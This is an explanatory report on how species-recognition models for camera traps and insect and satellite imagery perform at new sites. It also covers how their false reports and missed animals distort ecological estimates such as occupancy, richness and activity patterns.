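A project can run the largest models if it collects the memory cards from its cameras and processes the photographs on a server. But some projects need an answer within minutes, for example to warn a village that an elephant is approaching. Many remote sites have no connection fast enough to send every photograph, and sending them drains the battery. The camera then has to do the recognition itself.

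A model that runs on a monitoring device has to fit within the device's memory and processing power. At two bytes per weight, the image network of the largest Perception Encoder takes up about 3.8 gigabytes, while the small version takes up about 0.2. The large network has about 21 times as many weights and processes four times as many pixels, so if both networks cut the image into patches of the same size, it needs very roughly 80 times as much arithmetic per photograph. The text network doesn't have to run on the device, because engineers can process the list of labels in advance and store the results there.

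For a project that runs its model on the camera, the relevant ImageNet-A score is the small model's 62.4%, not the largest model's 92.6%. The small model makes about five times as many errors as the largest on ImageNet-A, but only about one and a half times as many on ordinary ImageNet. A test on easy photographs would therefore not reveal most of what the project loses by choosing the smaller model.

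Developers can transfer some of a large model's ability to a small one through distillation. Bolya and colleagues ran both models on the same pictures and captions, and trained the small one to reproduce the large one's similarity scores. From these scores, the small model learns which wrong captions are nearly right, which it couldn't learn from the correct caption alone. They report that distillation considerably improved the small model. It scores seven points higher on ImageNet-A than SigLIP 2's small version, but still gets more than a third of the photographs wrong.

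## Recognition of species and land cover in new places

A vision model, whether it runs on the camera or on a server, is one of several steps in recording a passing animal in a database, and other steps can fail too.

### From a triggered camera to a record

When a camera trap's sensor reacts to heat or motion, the camera takes a short burst of pictures, often about one per second. Wind and rising warm air also trigger the sensor, so many pictures show no animal. An object detector draws boxes around possible animals in each picture. MegaDetector, an open-source detector that many projects use, has only three labels: animal, person and vehicle. A species classifier then labels the contents of each animal box, and the software stores the label, its confidence score, the time and the camera's name in a database.

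Classifiers trained in one region sometimes failed catastrophically in another, where the backgrounds and some of the species were new. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) therefore proposed, in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, training one detector on pictures from many countries and a separate classifier for each region's species.

Errors outside the recognition model cause some wrong records. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, describes software that receives pictures over the mobile network and emails an alert when a chosen species appears. An early version opened a picture one second into a 40-second upload, found no animal in the partial image and sent no alert. Fergus also warns that pairing a model with the wrong list of class names produces wrong labels with high confidence, so the software rejects any list of the wrong length.

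An insect trap usually has a camera above a sticky card or a lit screen. One picture may contain hundreds of insects, which the program has to separate before labeling them. Satellites photograph the ground on a schedule, and software cuts the images into tiles and labels each tile or pixel with a type of land cover or land use.

### Why a fixed camera invites shortcuts

Transferability is how well a model keeps its accuracy when the place, season, camera or mix of species changes. A drop in accuracy that looks small can mean a large rise in errors. A model that is right 95% of the time at familiar sites and 80% of the time at new ones makes errors four times as often at the new sites.

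A camera strapped to a tree takes thousands of pictures of the same rocks and bushes, and the animals that visit most often differ from site to site. Suppose one camera at a waterhole takes 2,900 pictures of deer and 100 of foxes, while another at a fox den takes 100 of deer and 2,900 of foxes. A classifier that had learned only to tell the two places apart would label about 97% of the pictures correctly. This is the same problem as with the chamois and the roe deer, but the shortcut is even easier to learn because every picture from the waterhole has the same stump in the same corner. The fault would show up in pictures from a third camera, but not in new pictures from these two.

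Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran this kind of test with 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They started with a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further on 13,553 pictures that ten of the cameras had taken on even-numbered days. Then they tested it on pictures from the same ten cameras on odd-numbered days, and on pictures from nine other cameras. Training and testing used the same 15 animals or groups of animals, and the overall mix of species was similar in both tests, so the main difference was the camera and the scene in front of it.

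| Pictures given to the classifier | Accuracy at known cameras | Accuracy at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 80.9% | 59.0% |
| Animals cropped out along boxes drawn by people | 91.9% | 80.4% |

Cropping helped a great deal at the new cameras, as it did on ImageNet-A. But even with cropped pictures, the classifier made 2.4 times as many errors at new cameras as at known ones. A cropped picture still includes some background, and a new camera may have a different flash, height or distance from the path, so the table doesn't show how many of the extra errors come from the background.

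Extra pictures from the same ten cameras hardly helped. In another experiment, with cropped pictures, accuracy at new cameras was 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all. From the trend across species, Beery and colleagues estimated that a class needed about 10,000 training pictures to reach the same error rate at new cameras as it did with 500 at known ones. They expected the gap to narrow with far more than ten training cameras, but didn't test that.

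The ability to detect animals carried over to new cameras better than the ability to identify their species. The detectors' mean average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, fell from about 77% at familiar cameras to 71% at new ones. When the researchers used the frame with the highest-confidence detection from each burst, it was about 85% at both. However, finding 95% of the animals meant accepting so many low-confidence detections that only 1% of detections were correct. Detectors have improved greatly since then.

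### The WILDS tasks

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) turned the problem into a standard test with many more cameras. It is a collection of ten tasks in which the test data differ from the training data in realistic ways. Its camera-trap task, iWildCam, has 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras. According to *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021), models learn to identify 182 species from about 130,000 photographs taken by 243 of the cameras, and the final test uses photographs from 48 other cameras.

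The main score is macro F1, which is the average across species of $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. Each species has equal weight, so a rare cat counts as much as a common deer. In the earlier lynx example, F1 drops from 0.73 in the forest to 0.40 in the snowy valley, a far larger drop than in accuracy.

On all ten tasks, models with ordinary training did substantially worse under the changed conditions, and the special training methods available at the time didn't eliminate the difference. However, Koh and colleagues had chosen tasks that showed a large drop, and they list others in which a change of place or time did little harm, including object recognition for self-driving cars in different locations. WILDS therefore shows that changed conditions can seriously reduce models' performance in wildlife monitoring, but not how often this happens.

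The satellite task has 523,846 images, each showing one of 62 kinds of building or land use, such as a school or a shopping mall. The training images are from earlier years than the test images. A standard model correctly labelled 55.3% of the test images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa.

The training images included every region, though in different proportions from the test, so Africa wasn't a new place for this model. The scarcity of African training images may have caused the gap, or the African images may show kinds of building that are harder to label anywhere. In either case, a worldwide average would have hidden the problem from someone mapping land use in Kenya. Methods that work on ordinary photographs may not solve it. Koh and colleagues cite Xie and others, who found that a method that made models more robust on a standard set of pictures consistently made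 them less robust on satellite images.

### SpeciesNet at home and in Africa

SpeciesNet, a classifier from Google, was trained on more than 65 million labelled pictures, which came from many more places than the training pictures for any of these models. It has 2,498 categories. It works together with MegaDetector and processes about 30,000 pictures a day on a standard laptop. If it can't identify the species, it returns a broader label such as "bovidae family" (cattle, antelopes and their relatives) or "animal".

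*Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports Google's own results from camera-trap projects kept out of training. Fergus tested SpeciesNet independently on pictures from a Kenyan savanna, a Namibian desert and a Malawian woodland.

| | Google's test | Fergus's test |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the animal | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| Names a species rather than a broader group | 83% | 57% |
| Is right when it names a species | 94.5% | 93.6% |
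| Returns the correct species, over all pictures | about 78% | 53.0% |

The 78% comes from multiplying the two figures above it. SpeciesNet's species labels were almost as reliable in Africa as in Google's test, but it gave far fewer of them. It gave a correct but broader label for another 31.7% of the African pictures, so about 85% had a correct label of some kind. A ranger waiting for a rhinoceros alert can't use the label "mammal", which is why Fergus counted it as wrong, but "bovidae family" is quite useful to someone sorting a memory card before an expert checks it.

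Fergus compared SpeciesNet with three models trained on the same African pictures. DeepFaune-SSA combines MegaDetector with a classifier for 33 groups of sub-Saharan animals. The other two, both YOLO models, find and name animals in a single step.

| Model | Finds the animal | Correct species |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-SSA | 98.4% | 90.1% |
| SpeciesNet | 97.7% | 53.0% |
| YOLOv10x | 76.6% | 55.6% |
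| YOLO26x | 75.5% | 54.7% |

DeepFaune-SSA's classifier needed only 52,292 regional pictures, although it started from a general image network already trained on a very large collection of unlabelled pictures. The classifier had the highest recall for all 26 species in the test, and its accuracy was between 89% and 91% in all three habitats. SpeciesNet's accuracy was only 34.2% in the Malawian woodland.

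The comparison favours DeepFaune-SSA in one important way. Fergus included only pictures of animals that DeepFaune-SSA has labels for. It chose from 33 labels, while SpeciesNet chose from everything on its much longer list that might occur in the country. The pictures came from a public repository and were not in DeepFaune-SSA's training data, but some may have been in SpeciesNet's, which included public repositories. If this affected the comparison, it would have helped SpeciesNet. Fergus also developed the alerting software for which DeepFaune-SSA was the case study.

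The two systems differ by much less than 37 percentage points in how often they give false labels. SpeciesNet gave a wrong species in about 4% of pictures and a wrong broader group in 7.8%, or roughly 11% together. DeepFaune-SSA gave a wrong species in about 8%. Most of DeepFaune-SSA's advantage therefore comes from naming a species where SpeciesNet gives a less specific label, and on these pictures the named species was usually correct. At a site with many animals missing from its species list, this tendency would produce more false records.

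### One camera in different months

A model can also lose accuracy at the same site as leaves fall, snow arrives and migrating animals come and go. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined this with pictures from 546 cameras, each covering at least six months. The study used BioCLIP 2, a vision-language model for biology that can match pictures to more than 800,000 species.

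Without local training, BioCLIP 2 was more than 90% accurate at 161 cameras, but only 50% to 80% accurate at 162 others. These figures are averages of the accuracy for each species, so common animals don't dominate them. The test was easier than it could have been because Jeon and colleagues gave the model a list of the species present at each camera, kept only pictures with a clearly detected animal of a single species, and assessed the rarest species separately. Researchers who don't know in advance which species are present should expect lower accuracy.

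The obvious remedy is to train the model further on labelled pictures from the camera itself. The researchers divided each camera's pictures into periods of about a month, trained on everything up to the end of one period and tested on the next. They give separate results for 20 of the cameras.

| Model | Average accuracy over 20 cameras |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without local training | 75.8% |
| With ordinary further training | 53.2% |
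| With improved further training | 82.2% |

Ordinary further training reduced accuracy at all 20 cameras, at one from 66.0% to 11.4%. Jeon and colleagues give two reasons. A single camera may photograph hundreds of one species and hardly any of another, so the model learns to favour the common one. The mix of animals and the background also change from month to month. The improved method adjusts only a small part of the network's weights and makes errors on rare species count for more. It raised accuracy at 15 of the 20 cameras and lowered it at the other five. Accuracy improved at all eight cameras where BioCLIP 2 had started below 71%, so local training seems most worthwhile where the original model is poor. A project first needs some labelled pictures from its cameras to find out where that is the case.

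### Can any benchmark predict accuracy at a new site?

In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue that test scores are a poor guide to how a model will perform elsewhere. Their article is an opinion piece in *PLOS Biology* and contains no new experiment.

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray argue that a benchmark score on held-out pictures is good for comparing models under the same conditions, but that developers also cite it as evidence that a model will work in other places. This second use assumes that the test pictures vary in the same ways as pictures in the field. They consider this impossible for an open-ended task such as recognising an animal in the wild, because distance, angle, background and the other species present combine in practically endless ways. Any finite test will miss some of the combinations found at a new site, so the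 error rate there may be quite different. They conclude that the only true evaluation for a given use is a test on data from that use.

In a study by Tabak and others, a network trained on more than 3 million camera-trap pictures from 18 studies in the United States was about 97% accurate on familiar data, but its accuracy fell to as low as 36% on other collections from the same region. The 36% was the worst result rather than a typical one, but a project can't know beforehand that its own result will be better.

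*Towards Application-Specific Evaluation of Vision Models* (2025) found that the models that best located pigeons' body parts were not the best for working out where the birds were looking. The benchmark didn't measure what the biologists wanted to know. This is a good reason to test a model on its actual task, but it isn't evidence about how well models work in new places.

The argument is weakest where it concludes that test scores don't predict performance because no test covers everything. An opinion poll can give a useful estimate without questioning every voter, provided the sample is fair. Similarly, if a benchmark's cameras are a fair sample of the places where people put cameras, its results can be used to estimate the average accuracy at other sites and how widely accuracy will vary. For a new camera like the 546 that Jeon and colleagues studied, BioCLIP 2 has about a 29% chance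 of exceeding 90% accuracy and about a 30% chance of scoring between 50% and 80%. The benchmark can't show which of these ranges a particular camera will fall into.

Published scores are also more reliable than O'Shea-Wheller and Murray suggest when they call most or all of them severely misleading outside tightly constrained tasks. Google's figures for finding animals and for the reliability of a species label were within two percentage points of what Fergus found in Africa. Only the figure for how often SpeciesNet names a species was badly off, by 26 points, though that error would have seriously misled someone using the figure to plan an alert system.

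Models trained across varied sites have had some success. DeepFaune-SSA stayed near 90% in three countries that contributed no training data. AIhub's *Wildlife researchers train AI to better identify animal species* (2025) reports on a model for bighorn sheep that was about as accurate at new sites within a region as at its training sites, provided the training pictures had varied enough backgrounds. It reached almost 90% with only 10,000 training pictures. According to ENN's *AI Cuts Wildlife Tracking Time From Months to Days*, a study by Washington State University and Google found that fully automatic labels led to the same ecological conclusions as expert labels in roughly 85% to 90% of cases, though the conclusions sometimes differed for rare or difficult species.

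But Tabak's network had also learned from many sites, so varied training data doesn't guarantee accuracy in new places. Tests on familiar projects can also overstate how well a good model will do elsewhere. DeepFaune-SSA's classifier had a macro F1 of 0.99 on pictures from cameras that were not in its training data but belonged to projects that were. On new projects, the full system had 0.90. Part of that drop comes from adding the detector, which missed 1.6% of the animals, but most of it must have another cause.

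There is therefore a strong case for local testing, even though the argument for it is overstated. Accuracy varies so much between cameras that someone responsible for one of them can't rely on a good average. The model's confidence may not help either, since Murray says in the University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren’t as smart as we think* that a wildlife model can be working badly while it "seems very confident in its conclusions".

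### Species that have no label

A classifier makes errors on animals that aren't on its list, however accurate it is on the species that are. SpeciesNet's categories don't include the musky rat-kangaroo or the orange-footed scrubfowl, for instance, so the Wildlife Observatory of Australia trained its own version with these and other local species.

The problem is likely to be worse in insect traps. Biologists have named about a million insect species, and a single trap can catch hundreds of them. Suppose 20% of the insects in a trap belong to species that are not on the classifier's list, and the classifier is 90% accurate on the rest. If it has no option to decline, it labels every unlisted insect wrongly, so only 72% of its labels are correct. A test that used only listed species would still give an accuracy of 90%. A trap's uniform background reduces the risk of background shortcuts, but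 it doesn't help the classifier with unlisted species.

SpeciesNet's broader labels partly solve this problem for vertebrates. If a classifier labels an unfamiliar wallaby "marsupial", the record is correct and an expert can refine it later.

### Absurd labels, similar species and missed animals

The most common type of error depends on the kind of system. In Fergus's test, the YOLO models' most common error was missing an animal. YOLOv10x found nothing in about a quarter of the pictures, including 847 with a spotted hyena and 624 with a warthog. When the YOLO models found an animal, they named it correctly 72% of the time.

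When a model misses an animal, there is no wrong label for anyone to notice. At one site in Kenya, Project PARC uses YOLO26x to reduce conflict between people and elephants, and an elephant alert opens a valve on the water supply to a shared well. If the model misses the elephant, the valve stays shut. The software could run DeepFaune-SSA instead, which takes about 3.2 seconds per picture on eight processor threads, compared with 0.85 seconds for YOLO26x. Fergus suggests that the site consider switching.

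When a separate detector finds nearly all the animals, confusion between similar species becomes the main problem. DeepFaune-SSA labelled 93 impalas as common duikers (a smaller antelope), 90 spotted hyenas as jackals, 76 aardvarks as giant pangolins and 68 elands as bongos. Such mistakes often happened in infrared night pictures, which have no colour. The test pictures contained no giant pangolins or bongos, so a shorter species list for each site would have ruled out those 144 wrong labels, though the next-best label might also have been wrong.

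Beery and colleagues saw similar errors in 2018, some with high confidence. Their classifier labelled a bobcat as a domestic cat in all three frames of a burst, with an average confidence of 82%, and labelled another bobcat, in an unusual pose, as a raccoon with 84% confidence. *To crop or not to crop* (Ahumada, Beery and colleagues, 2024), the research paper behind SpeciesNet, identifies small animals as another weak point.

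Errors like the one with the dragonfly seem to be less common in these systems, partly because a classifier whose labels are all African animals can't output "manhole cover". The detector can still mistake a stump for an animal or a spider web for a person, which adds a false record to the database. Fergus's test couldn't measure these errors because every picture in it showed an animal.

General chat models have no such list, and their errors can be much stranger. In *Is conservation AI ready?*, Paez Salamanca (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to name the family, genus and species in 10,000 iNaturalist photographs of vertebrates that occur in Colombia. It named the correct species in 9.5% of the photographs, with accuracy ranging from 2.6% for amphibians to 18.9% for reptiles. For a typical family of fish, 18.8% of the wrong answers named an animal that was not among the fishes in the study.

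These results should be treated with caution. The model had been instructed to name a species even when its confidence was low, and it labelled only 154 of its 10,000 answers as highly confident. The photographs came from people rather than camera traps. The 4.5% accuracy for birds is so low that it is worth checking the procedure for faults, such as mismatched names. Paez Salamanca also fitted curves that give more weight to confident answers. These curves predict about 22% accuracy even for species with few public photographs, which is more than twice the raw average for all species, so the raw counts are the safer evidence.

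The study began with a real camera-trap picture of a small mammal in northern Colombia. ChatGPT had identified the animal as a cacomistle, a relative of the raccoon that lives from southern Mexico to Panama, although the request included the country where the picture was taken. An expert identified it as an opossum. A cacomistle is a reasonable guess from the animal's shape, so a volunteer might well have accepted the label and recorded the species in a country where it isn't known to live.

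## What wrong labels do to ecological estimates

Mistakenly recording a cacomistle in Colombia adds one wrong entry to a database. Ecologists mostly use such databases to estimate something about a whole population or place. Some of these estimates can stay accurate despite many wrong labels, while others change because of a single wrong label.

Species richness is the number of species at a place. Occupancy is the share of sites where a species lives. An activity pattern is a curve that shows how active a species is at each hour of the day.

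| Estimate | Effect of false reports | Effect of missed animals |
|---|---|---|
| Species richness | One is enough to add a species | None, unless the classifier misses every image of a species |
| Occupancy | One is enough to make an empty site look occupied | Small if the animal passes the camera often |
| Activity pattern | They mix in the hours of another species | They distort the curve if they are more common at some hours, such as at night |

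### How rarity lowers precision

Suppose a project has 100,000 images, 100 of which show a rare species. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, so it finds 90 of the 100 images but also wrongly labels about 500 of the other 99,900 as the rare species. Only 90 of the roughly 590 images it labels as the species actually show it, a precision of 15%. Its accuracy over all the images is still about 99.5%.

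In general,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

where $r$ is the recall, $f$ is the false-positive rate and $\pi$ is the prevalence, the share of images that show the species. The table applies the formula to the same classifier at four levels of prevalence.

| Images of the species, out of 100,000 | True reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
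| 100 | 90 | 500 | 15.3% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 495 | 64.5% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 450 | 95.2% |

A precision measured in one place can therefore be much too high for another where the species is rarer, even if the classifier recognises it equally well in both. To reach 90% precision with 100 images of the species, the classifier could make only ten false reports. That would require a false-positive rate of 0.01%, fifty times lower.

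### One false report at an empty site

Cameras miss animals, so the share of sites where a species is recorded usually underestimates the share of sites where it lives. To correct for this, ecologists divide a survey into periods, such as days, and fit an occupancy model. The simplest version has two unknowns: the probability $\psi$ that the species lives at a site, and the probability $p$ of detecting it there in any one period. If the species appears only in the second of three periods, the probability of that record is $\psi(1-p)p(1-p)$. If it never appears, the probability is $\psi(1-p)^3 + (1-\psi)$, because the species may have been present but undetected, or absent. Sites where the species is detected in only some periods show how often the survey misses it, and therefore how many sites with no record are probably occupied.

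The standard model makes no such allowance for false reports. A single detection makes a site count as certainly occupied.

Suppose the species is absent from a site where the camera takes 1,000 images, and the false-positive rate is again 0.5%. The probability of at least one false report is

$$1 - 0.995^{1000} \approx 99.3\%$$

With 100 images, the chance of at least one false detection would be 39%, so a longer survey makes this problem worse, though it makes missed animals less of a problem. If the species appears in 20 images, even a classifier with a recall of 50% has about a one in a million chance of missing it in all of them.

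Both calculations assume that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one image doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely. A fixed camera breaks this assumption because it photographs the same background thousands of times. Suppose 10 of 200 empty sites have a stump that the classifier mistakes for the species in 10% of images, and the other 190 sites produce no false records. The average false-positive rate is still 0.5%, but only 5% of the sites get a false record instead of 99.3%.

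But the false reports at those ten sites are harder to recognise as errors. Each site has about 100 of them spread over many days, a pattern you might also see if the animal lived there. Misses can cluster too, as when a classifier labelled a bobcat as a domestic cat in all three frames of a burst.

### Tests in Kenya and Nepal

Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, measured how a classifier's training affects all three estimates. They trained four convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, using 82,300 labelled images from 176 cameras in Kenya's Maasai Mara and 40,308 from 148 cameras around Bardia National Park in Nepal. They then retrained ResNet-50 with wrong labels on 1% to 50% of the training images, or with as little as 1% of the original training set. They discarded every answer below 70% confidence and compared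 the resulting estimates with those from expert labels.

Estimates of species richness held up despite up to 10% wrong training labels and the loss of half the training images. When more than 10% of the labels were wrong, the estimates were too low. The wrong labels had made the networks less confident, so more answers fell below the 70% confidence threshold and rarer species disappeared from the records. The design of the network made little difference.

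Bevan and colleagues compared conclusions about occupancy, or where each species lives. In Kenya, they looked at whether occupancy rose or fell with distance from settlements, farms and other human infrastructure. In Nepal, they compared occupancy in the national park with occupancy on unprotected land.

| Species | Training images | Higher occupancy, by expert labels | Result with network labels |
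|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 4,424 | Far from infrastructure | Same, even with 10% wrong training labels |
| Elephant | 549 | Far from infrastructure | Same, even with 10% wrong training labels |
| Eland | 407 | Far from infrastructure | No clear effect |
| Grey langur | 391 | In the park | Same, even with many wrong training labels |
| Sambar (a deer) | 265 | In the park | Missed by the standard ResNet-50 |
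| Nilgai (an antelope) | 185 | Outside the park | Never found |

The number of training images is only part of the explanation, since the langur had slightly fewer than the eland. Resemblance to another species also matters. Expert labels showed no clear effect of infrastructure on Grant's gazelle, but many of the networks' labels showed one. Bevan and colleagues suspect that the networks had confused this species with the similar Thomson's gazelle, which is more common near infrastructure.

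Some of the more poorly trained networks found the correct result for sambar, which the standard network had missed. But they were also labelling a growing range of other animals "sambar", and these false reports probably produced the correct result by accident.

For activity patterns, the researchers measured how much the curve from network labels overlapped with the curve from expert labels, where 1 is a perfect match. Most species scored between 0.8 and 1. The curves were also robust to 10% wrong labels and a halved training set. Their errors were mainly overestimates of daytime activity. Because activity patterns depend on the times of many detections, they followed the classifier's accuracy more closely than occupancy estimates did. Adding wrong training labels made the classifier less accurate but had no consistent effect on the size of the occupancy errors.

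These results are somewhat optimistic. The training and test images came from the same cameras, so the study didn't test accuracy at new sites. The team excluded species with fewer than 20 expert labels in the test set. It also left species that the network detected fewer than 20 times out of the activity comparison, instead of counting them as failures. The team cropped the training images to boxes that people had drawn around the animals. If it cropped the test images the same way, the network had little chance of recording a stump as an animal.

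### Rabbits and hares in Doñana

Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues (2025), in *Essential tools but overlooked bias*, gave classifiers far more opportunity to make false reports. Their 51,588 images came from 35 cameras in Doñana National Park in Spain, and 60% of them showed no animal, person or vehicle. The team compared expert labels with those of online volunteers and two AI systems. One system was an EfficientNet they had trained largely on images from the park, and the other was DeepFaune, which predates the sub-Saharan version that Fergus tested. Both systems accepted answers with a confidence of about 25% or more.

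The team then fitted standard occupancy models to 30 days of each set of labels. The table gives the median predicted occupancy across the park.

| Animals | Experts | Volunteers | EfficientNet | DeepFaune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 0.980 | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| European badger | 0.762 | 0.825 | 0.540 | 0.686 |
| Rabbits and hares | 0.237 | 0.173 | 0.548 | 0.761 |

Deer lived almost everywhere, so there were few empty sites where the AI could falsely report them. Rabbits and hares appeared in fewer than 1% of the images, and the AI labels more than doubled or tripled their estimated occupancy. For wild boar and foxes, the AI estimates were too high where the animals were scarce and too low where they were common. These errors make areas look more alike than they are on the map that a park manager would use to decide which ones to protect.

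Volunteers missed more badgers than either AI system, but their occupancy estimate was slightly closer to the experts'. This fits the idea that false reports distort occupancy estimates more than misses do. Santoro and colleagues tested this idea in a simulation, varying precision and recall between 50% and 100% for species with different occupancies and detection probabilities. Precision had about 23 times as much influence on the error in estimated occupancy as recall.

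The standard occupancy model corrects for misses but not for false reports, which explains the simulation result better than the team's own explanation does. The team says that a later correct detection can make up for a miss within the same period, while one false image marks the whole period as a detection. That is true of real surveys, but in the simulation the team added errors to whole periods instead of single images.

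With only 35 cameras, the exact occupancy figures are uncertain, and a stricter confidence threshold would probably have removed some of the false reports. Stricter thresholds also discard true reports, so the difference in thresholds may be one reason why AI labels inflated the estimates for a rare group in Doñana but tended to remove rare species in Kenya and Nepal.

### Correcting for false reports

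An occupancy model can include the probability of a false report. *Using informative priors to account for identifiability issues in occupancy models* (Monchy, Etienne and Gimenez, 2025) illustrates this with values based on a study of lynx in France. The example assumes that lynx live at 80% of sites and that a camera detects them there in half of all periods. The classifier correctly identifies 90% of these detections, but it reports a lynx in 30% of periods without one.

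An occupied site then produces a report in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of periods, and an empty one in 30%. Suppose a site has a report only in the second of three periods. The probability that it is occupied and has this record is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.077, and the probability that it is empty and has this record is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.029. The site therefore has a 72% chance of being occupied, whereas the standard model would treat it as certainly occupied.

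In simulations with 30 sites and 36 periods, the standard model estimated that lynx lived at every site. The extended model did much better, but it needed a lot of data. The standard deviation of its occupancy estimates was 0.22 with 12 periods, which is too imprecise for most purposes, and 0.08 with 36.

The extended model also has more unknowns than the reports alone can determine, so it can't distinguish animals the camera missed from those the classifier missed. In one simulated dataset, a camera that detected lynx in 90% of periods with a classifier that recognised 66% of them fitted exactly as well as a camera at 50% with a classifier at 93%. Estimated occupancy was 0.74 in both cases, so the problem matters mainly when detection probability is also of interest. The model must also assume that a true identification is more likely than a false one, because otherwise its estimates may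 swap the occupied and empty sites.

Researchers can supply the missing information by checking some of the records or including sites where they know whether the species is present. Monchy and colleagues propose using the classifier's recall from earlier tests as a starting assumption, which takes less work. This reduced the average error in the detection probability from 0.13 to 0.02. They expect a classifier's performance to carry over to other datasets, but the results from new cameras make that doubtful. Their model also treats periods as independent and, in the form they tested, error rates as the same at every site. If a stump triggers false reports at one empty site in most periods, the model will probably count that site as occupied.

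Another approach uses the classifier's scores, not just its labels. *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* (Haucke, Harrell and colleagues, 2026) treats a high score as evidence that the animal was there on a given day, and estimates how strong that evidence is. Suppose cameras at occupied sites detect a species on 10% of days, and a particular score is 20 times as common on those days as on others. At an occupied site, that score raises the odds of a true detection from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of 69%.

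Uneven scores can mislead an occupancy model. For most species in the study, days without the animal had higher scores at occupied sites than at sites that were probably empty. An earlier method estimated occupancy and the meaning of the scores together, so errors in one could reinforce errors in the other. Haucke and colleagues estimate the meaning of the scores first and keep that estimate fixed when they fit the occupancy model.

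They tested this with SpeciesNet's scores for 25 species in the iWildCam photographs. Before experts had checked any records, agreement with a model based on complete human labels averaged 0.62 across four measures for which 1 is perfect. Agreement improved quickly once experts checked a few well-chosen days. But the team left out the rarest species, which are difficult to model even with complete labels, so the test doesn't cover the species for which low precision is likely to be worst.

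False reports also distort estimates of population size. *Towards Automated Animal Density Estimation with Acoustic Spatial Capture-Recapture* (2023) describes a simulation based on sound recordings of Hainan gibbons, in which failing to account for false reports made the estimated density 17% too high. Methods that used the program's confidence in each call removed nearly all of this error.

### What a wrong estimate can change

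The error for rabbits and hares in Doñana could also affect the endangered Iberian lynx, which depends on rabbits for food. Rabbits have declined sharply there, but a manager who used DeepFaune's labels without correction would conclude that rabbits or hares live in about three quarters of the park, when expert labels suggest about a quarter. The manager might then see no need to restore their habitat.

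False reports can also make a decline look smaller than it is. Suppose a species disappears from half its sites, so that its occupancy falls from 40% to 20%, and 30% of the empty sites have a false report both before and after the decline. If every occupied site has a report, the share of sites with a report falls from 58% to 44%. The species appears to have lost about a quarter of its sites when it has lost half.

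If a classifier stops reporting a species, people may wrongly conclude that the species has gone, and a programme might then stop protecting a site where the animal still lives. Replacing the classifier can also look like a change in the wildlife. In Doñana, switching from EfficientNet to DeepFaune would have raised the estimated occupancy of rabbits and hares from 0.55 to 0.76 with no change in where the animals lived.

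Such mistakes could affect formal assessments of extinction risk, because guidance for the IUCN Red List, the international list of threatened species, recognises occupancy models as suitable. Haucke and colleagues mention this guidance but report no case of wrong labels changing a species' status.

### One model in many programmes

If many programmes use the same classifier, they may all make the same mistake. Suppose 20 programmes estimate a species' occupancy with different classifiers, with independent errors of typically about 10 percentage points. The errors partly cancel, and the average of the 20 estimates is typically off by about 2 points. If all 20 use one classifier that overestimates occupancy by 10 points, the average is also 10 points too high, and their agreement could be mistaken for confirmation. Using different classifiers would help less than this calculation suggests,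 because different networks tend to fail on many of the same images.

Galaz, Centeno and colleagues (2021), in *Machine intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*, write more broadly about AI in farming, forestry and environmental management. They define systemic risks as risks that arise from interactions between people, machines and the environment, and can cause disruption that spreads through the whole system. They describe transfer context bias, a source of error that occurs when people use a model in a setting it wasn't designed for. They expect this to happen when companies and individuals adopt off-the-shelf software.

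Galaz and colleagues' closest example is a set of forest-monitoring and carbon models developed in Australia and later used in Indonesia, where they caused controversy. They attribute the controversy only partly and tentatively to transfer context bias. The example also involves a single transfer rather than an error spreading across many programmes. They acknowledge that many of the risks they discuss are tentative and hard to quantify. A later chapter, Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Sustainability risks and allocative harms*, repeats the argument with hypothetical examples.

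Neither these works nor the studies by Bevan, Santoro and Haucke and their colleagues document a wildlife classifier causing the same error in several monitoring programmes. The risk is plausible, because many projects already use MegaDetector and a single SpeciesNet model can serve projects on several continents. But a shared model doesn't necessarily produce the same bias everywhere. SpeciesNet's accuracy varied widely between African habitats, and its false reports will also depend on local backgrounds and species.

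Sharing a model also lets its developers correct a fault once for everyone. But the correction won't change labels already in a database, so each programme would have to run the new version on its old images, if it has kept them.

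## Testing and supervising a model in a monitoring programme

In Doñana, the same AI labels gave accurate occupancy estimates for deer and useless ones for rabbits and hares. So it makes little sense to call a model accurate in general. A model is fit for use if its errors on images from a particular place are too small to change the answer to a particular question. Before testing a model, the project team has to write down the question, which cameras it covers and how much error of each kind is acceptable.

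The distinction between red and grey squirrels matters in Britain because the red is protected and the grey is invasive. In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) compared DeepFaune, which has one label for all squirrels, with DeepFaune-UK, a version he had adapted to 28 classes of British animals. He ran both on 20,212 images from MammalWeb, a British project in which volunteers set up camera traps and label the pictures.

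| What counts as correct | DeepFaune | DeepFaune-UK |
|---|---|---|
| The exact species | 56.5% | 88.8% |
| The right group, such as "squirrel" | 91.4% | 88.8% |

Which model is better depends on the labels the project needs. DeepFaune-UK has separate labels for red and grey squirrels, but it may not be able to tell them apart. The test contained only three images of red squirrels, all from one burst, and the model labelled all three "grey squirrel".

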